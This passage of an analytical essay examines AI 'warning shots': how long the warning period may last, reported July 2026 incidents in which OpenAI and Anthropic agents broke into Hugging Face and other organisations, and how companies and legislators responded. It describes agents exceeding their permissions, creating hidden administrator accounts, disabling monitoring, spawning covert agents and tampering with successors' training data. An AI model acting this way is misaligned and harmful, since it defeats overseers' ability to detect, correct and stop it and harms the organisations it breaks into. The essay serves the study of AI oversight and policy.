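| Progress compared with the old rate | Length of the warning period | Time left for repair |
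|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 180 days | 74 days |
| 1.1 times | 164 days | 58 days |
| 1.4 times | 129 days | 23 days |
| 1.9 times | 95 days | None (11 days short) |
| 2.9 times | 62 days | None (44 days short) |

AI could also speed up repairs, as Anthropic's automated researchers did with small models. It would do less to shorten the time people need to agree on what happened. Under these assumptions, developers would gain more from detecting attempts earlier than from speeding up repairs, because detection took the largest share of the 106 days and monitoring can shorten it a lot.

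### Cotra's six-month forecast

In August 2026, Cotra forecast that agents would quite likely be able to keep up a covert presence inside an AI company within six months, unless security improved dramatically. She doesn't rule out that they already can. If her forecast is right, the warning period is close to its end.

She uses "covert presence" to mean agents that keep running without any human knowing about them. A person had given OpenAI's July agents a task and a budget, and the agents spent much of their time thinking about how much of the budget was left. Agents with an employee's level of access could start new agents, turn off the monitoring and tell the new agents to help the others cheat. A hundred or a thousand extra agents might use too little computing power for anyone to notice. Companies train new models every few weeks, and the hidden agents could recruit each one by sending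 it instructions or tampering with its training data.

This forecast is about the first step, not an AI takeover within six months. In Cotra's story, the hidden agents might have to wait a long time while companies and governments hand over more of their work to AI.

Cotra also thinks that the events of July may be the clearest warning of this kind that people ever get. The agents were skilled enough to do serious harm but had little interest in hiding it from people. Later agents may think more about people, perhaps because companies begin to include human judgement in their training scores. They might also reason in a form that people can't read, or interfere with the AI tools that investigators rely on. Cotra points out that breaking into Hugging Face wasn't very important to the agents' plans. If they had left it alone, the public might never have heard about the message board.

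Cotra's forecast depends heavily on how good security is, and OpenAI has since improved its own. She doubts that developers can find every hole before the agents do, but security may not have to prevent every break-in. Staying hidden for months is much harder than gaining access for a weekend, because the agents must also avoid every later check.

Earlier evidence suggests the same difference. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a previous METR report found that agents could secretly start small deployments of their own, but that these failed under thorough investigation. The agents that took over part of OpenAI's research network on 19 July also failed to stay hidden. Their sudden activity set off an alarm almost at once, and the company removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Patel thinks agents may be closer to lasting access than this suggests. He cites Hugging Face's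 finding that the intruders had spread across 11 of its machines and could restart themselves, so the company had to wipe and rebuild a cluster.

Patel expects a slower pace, with AI-driven research taking off fully in the 2030s and superintelligence perhaps five to ten years away. Cotra accepts that this would give people more chances to find hidden agents, but she doesn't think having twice as long would obviously be enough. AI systems already make so many strange mistakes that an investigator might not suspect sabotage.

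The second part of her forecast is harder to test. Further incidents have come to light since July, so warnings have not stopped, though none has produced such a detailed record of the agents' reasoning. If staff discovered a covert presence, that would itself be a very strong warning. As of early December 2026, nearly three months of her six-month forecast period remained, and if no cases were known by the end, that would not show that she was wrong.

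### Reasons to expect a longer period

The best reason to expect a longer warning period is that AI abilities are uneven. Developers can train an agent to hack by letting a program score thousands of attempts. They can't easily train it the same way to predict what a company's board or a government will do, because these react slowly, rarely and often in private. An agent might learn to evade the engineer who reads its logs and still badly misjudge what a regulator would do.

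In that case, the warning period would end in stages. Small attempts inside a company might be the first to go unnoticed, because agents would only need to understand a few people and monitoring tools. Larger attempts would still be clumsy for some time, since they would affect many more people and give more of them a reason to respond. This is reassuring about the risk of a sudden takeover, but the later warnings would come from larger attempts, which might do much more damage.

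Frequent retraining could also lengthen the warning period. A model that developers replace after a few months has little time to learn from experience how they respond, and its successor may have to start again. But agents can leave information for later ones, as they did in OpenAI's package store. The published reports on July's incidents also explain in detail how people caught the agents. An agent that got its idea of the scorer from a research paper could use those reports to form an idea of how investigators work.

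Many companies also develop these systems, so if one misses the problem, another may still notice it. Between 8 July and 2 August 2026, eight developers released models that scored within eight points of each other on Epoch AI's index, a gap equal to less than seven months of progress at the average rate. These public releases showed no sign of what Carlsmith calls a concentrated take-off, in which one developer gets far ahead. Developers slightly behind the leader could use its incidents as warnings about their own next models.

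With more developers, the first clumsy attempt at gaining power is likely to come sooner, but so is the first misaligned system with global awareness, so the warning period would not necessarily be longer. Clumsy attempts would be easier to detect, though, because more people would be looking and could compare what they find.

Patel thinks independently trained models could help by reporting a conspiracy among the leading ones. Cotra doubts this, at least for models that anyone can download, because she expects them to be much weaker than the systems they would have to check. She thinks they are more useful for research, since outsiders can study them freely. AI development may also become concentrated in fewer companies. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to own most of the world's computing power from 2028. If he is right, most of the important warnings will first appear inside those two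 companies.

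## Whether developers and governments act on a warning

Even if people notice a clumsy attempt, understand it and know how to fix its cause in time, someone still has to accept the drawbacks of the fix. The battery company's head of engineering wants to keep the agent switched off until she has retrained it. The chief executive might agree with her whole report and still ask her to switch it back on, because the agent met its deadline and a rival is screening the same compounds.

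### Carrying on despite the risk

Carlsmith's third reason for not relying on warning shots is that some developers may keep building and releasing highly capable agents even if everyone knows that existing alignment methods are inadequate. Some will think the risk is lower than others do, and some will accept it for the sake of profit, power or an advantage over competitors. He finds it plausible that nearly all cautious actors will one day know that certain agents are prone to seek power, and that people will use those agents anyway. The cautious actors would then be under pressure to use them too.

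Differences in risk estimates matter more when there are many developers. Suppose eight developers see the same warning, and each estimates the chance that carrying on will end in disaster. Their estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A developer carries on if its estimate is below 5 percent. Each developer has about an 11 percent chance of carrying on, but the chance that at least one of the eight does so is about 59 percent. Similarly, in titotal's simulation of a thousand AIs, the most overconfident AI attacks first. Real developers share a lot of evidence, which would lower the 59 percent. A developer far behind the leaders could also carry on without adding much danger.

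Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at high levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, climate change was still getting worse. He thinks this is partly because many actors are involved, some of whom deny clear evidence, and partly because those who cause the damage don't bear most of it.

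He also sees many differences from climate change, notably that harm from AI might be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace, which should make people more willing to act. Nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, but OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in nine days after it began. However, people have had more than a century to respond to climate change, while the warning period for AI could last only months.

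### Reactions to past disasters

titotal expects people to react strongly even to small attacks. He points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and that airline passengers were still taking off their shoes at security 20 years later. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant held back nuclear power for decades, despite what he calls a surprisingly low death toll. If people saw an AI deliberately kill someone, he thinks the urge to clamp down would be incredibly strong.

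The response to 11 September was strong, but much of it was not aimed at the cause. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the United States went on to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. The shoe rule supports titotal's argument better than the attacks do, because it followed a failed bombing in December 2001, when a passenger tried to light explosives hidden in his shoe and nobody died. But checking shoes is a superficial fix, since it guards against only one way of carrying a bomb.

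Chernobyl is limited evidence that a serious accident leads countries to give up a technology. American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, so the 1986 accident cannot explain the whole decline in nuclear construction. Countries also reacted differently to the accident. Italy closed its plants after a referendum, while France kept building. A country that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, whereas an AI company that gives up its best model has nothing comparable to sell and may lose its customers to a rival.

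Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on AI that far surpasses humans, concludes from COVID-19 that a warning about AI would probably change little. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, recalls urging people to treat the pandemic as practice for AI by persuading governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought a ban should have been fairly easy to win, since the pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and few researchers wanted to do such work, yet in his view the campaign achieved "approximately nothing". He considers AI a harder case because it has enormous economic forces behind it and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

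One commenter replied that governments sometimes act well even before a disaster, as when they tracked dangerous asteroids or fixed computers that could have failed in 2000. Another, defending Soares, thought AI was a much harder problem than any of these. A third had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and came away thinking influencing policy was easy.

The main problem with Soares's example is that nobody has established whether the pandemic came from a laboratory. A government could believe that it didn't and see no reason for a ban. COVID is therefore weak evidence of how governments respond when the source of a danger is clear. The incidents of July 2026 are a better test in that respect, because OpenAI admitted that its own models had done the hacking.

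### Eight criteria for a successful warning

The August 2026 essay on warning shots, which sides with MIRI, lists eight criteria that an event must meet to lead to effective action. It grades AI-assisted pandemics, several military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that there might never be a warning that produces an adequate response. The essay leaves rogue autonomous systems for later work, so the grades below for the July incidents do not come from it, and some are debatable.

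| Criterion | What it requires | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Pass | Several developers reported incidents |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to react | Uncertain | People could still shut the agents down, but nobody knows how long the warning period is |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Fail | Nobody was hurt, and few people noticed any disruption |
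| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to be felt as a single moment | Pass | The main break-in took one weekend, and most disclosures came within weeks |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds | Uncertain | Safety researchers had predicted it, and sceptics could call it ordinary cheating |
| Attributed to AI | People see AI as a cause | Pass | Hugging Face blamed an AI system before it knew whose it was |
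| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Uncertain | Some politicians wanted restrictions, while others wanted better defences |
| Available response | Advocates have a workable policy ready | Uncertain | Legislators produced bills quickly, but the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not exist |

The incidents were least successful at making an impression, as Anthropic's case shows best. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company's models had hacked into three organisations during tests and that two of the organisations hadn't noticed. A break-in that even its victims don't notice is unlikely to frighten the public as a plane crash would.

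Backlash is harder to grade because a frightening hack also makes people want better hacking tools for defence. In its first statement, OpenAI argued that capable models should help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, and invited more teams to apply for access. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. These requests are sensible, but they increase demand for the kind of model that caused the damage.

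The 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* called the response to earlier warning signs a "collective shrug" and predicted that slightly bolder escape attempts would not be news. That prediction was wrong, since the July incidents drew attention and led to bills, lawsuits and hearings. Those responses do not show whether the incidents led anyone to slow down.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI's own response was probably the most expensive. Besides shutting down and encrypting the experimental model, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. On 26 August, OpenAI said that some work was slowly resuming, but that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company described the cost and delay as significant. It cited both the incident and the capabilities of its forthcoming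 Astra model as reasons for its stronger safeguards. Astra was available by November, so the pause did not delay the release of a more capable model for long.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has questioned whether a developer would withdraw a model even after catching it trying to escape. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers how to reduce the danger if developers knowingly keep using models that are scheming against them. Developers might do so without good reason, though even then they would plausibly spend much more on making the models safer.

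OpenAI's case doesn't settle the question, because the experimental model was never meant for release and the company lost no customers by shutting it down. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack. It could reasonably argue that customers use Sol with safeguards that the test lacked. Still, if Shlegeris's doubt is justified, we would expect OpenAI to keep the model that people were paying for, as it did.

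Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by reviewing 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, and found three incidents. According to Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026), Anthropic's models had got into a production database, published a malicious software package and scanned thousands of targets on the internet. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

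On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the tools are for use only if a slowdown becomes necessary.

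The letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure but doesn't mention it. Its stated concern is that AI could soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes the full text and comments from signatories. One OpenAI employee wrote that "recent events" had shown that alignment needed more resources than people had thought, so the incidents may have won the letter some support.

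OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but Soares, in comments that Mowshowitz reprints, accuses the signatories of "softpedaling" a danger that some experts put at 2 to 20 percent and others at over 90 percent. He says that if engineers disagreed in this way about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz thinks that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures, and that people need to prepare for a slowdown whether or not they want one now.

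Both companies later gave outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. In November 2026, OpenAI named METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that would work within agreed limits. The assessors can publish their findings, though both companies can remove some confidential material and OpenAI can request delays.

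These arrangements came after the incidents, though the incidents may not have caused them. They address a weakness of METR's earlier investigation, which began after the damage was done and whose scope OpenAI had set, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Assessors already inside a company could notice a problem as it develops, but they would still need someone with the authority to stop the work.

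### What governments did

Most of the early political responses referred directly to the incidents. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how their agents had escaped and calling for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). By September, senators had made similar demands (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

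A Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced another bill on 3 September to set security standards for AI agents. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, presents it as a response to the Hugging Face breach. Such standards might have prevented the July break-in but would not necessarily slow the development of more capable agents.

The same day, five state legislators behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California went further in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Bores, Gounardes and colleagues described agents that hacked companies and tried to trick people as "a warning shot to us all". They asked AI companies to agree immediately on a way of pacing development that outsiders could verify, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

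A Senate hearing on 30 September showed how hard it would be to reach an agreement. Senators disagreed about whether slowing down would hand the lead to China. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, and said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, also reports that an advocacy group sued OpenAI the day before the hearing, asking a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

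The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates unfair and deceptive business practices, has also been looking into Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer. CBS News (October 2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry is about protecting consumers, however, and could end without affecting the pace of AI development.

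Congress had not passed any of its three major proposals on advanced AI by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. The liability rule would cover a case like Hugging Face's, though that alone doesn't show that the incidents inspired it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. A 180-day warning period, as in the earlier illustration, would end a year before they took effect.

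### Agreeing on a response in advance

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

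Suppose two equally matched developers have just seen a serious warning. Each counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both continue, 6 percent if only one stops and 1 percent if both stop. If only one stops, it also loses 60 in business to its rival. If both stop, each loses 10 from the delay.

| | Rival continues | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer continues | −100 | 0 |
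| Developer stops | −120 | −20 |

Each developer is better off by 20 if it continues, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and each expects to lose 100, though each would lose only 20 if both stopped. They could solve this by agreeing to a pause, with a penalty of more than 20 for breaking it. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the penalty has to be more than 40. This is why the state legislators want a framework that outsiders can verify.

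The agreement also depends on how seriously each developer takes the risk. Suppose one developer thinks every chance of catastrophe is a tenth as large. It then expects to lose 10 if both continue and 11 if both stop, so it won't sign. If its estimates stay in the same proportion to each other, it will sign only once it puts the risk of both continuing above about 1.1 percent. A warning could therefore help even if no developer would stop alone, by convincing the most sceptical one that an agreement is worthwhile.

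The groundwork for responding to a warning has to be done before the warning comes. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how its author saw a computer talk and changed her view of AI almost at once, but only because she had spent years working out what such an event would mean. After a shock, governments tend to reach for whatever plan is ready, even a bad one, as the US did when it invaded Iraq after the September 11 attacks.

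*Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes that developers coordinate pauses based on tests of their models, cites a years-old survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the statement didn't define "sufficiently", so a company under commercial pressure could decide that its own model's capabilities weren't dangerous enough to require a pause.

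A useful commitment would be more specific. Before the next incident, the battery company could decide that any agent caught using another team's keys stays off until it passes new tests, even if it has just met an important deadline. It could also let the head of engineering enforce this without asking the chief executive. OpenAI has begun to write rules like these, specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

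Strict rules also give companies a reason not to look for problems. If every reported incident had led to a three-month pause, Anthropic might have hesitated to review 141,006 test runs. An agreement would need to punish concealment more heavily than incidents, and outside assessors would need enough access to find problems that a company had chosen not to look for.
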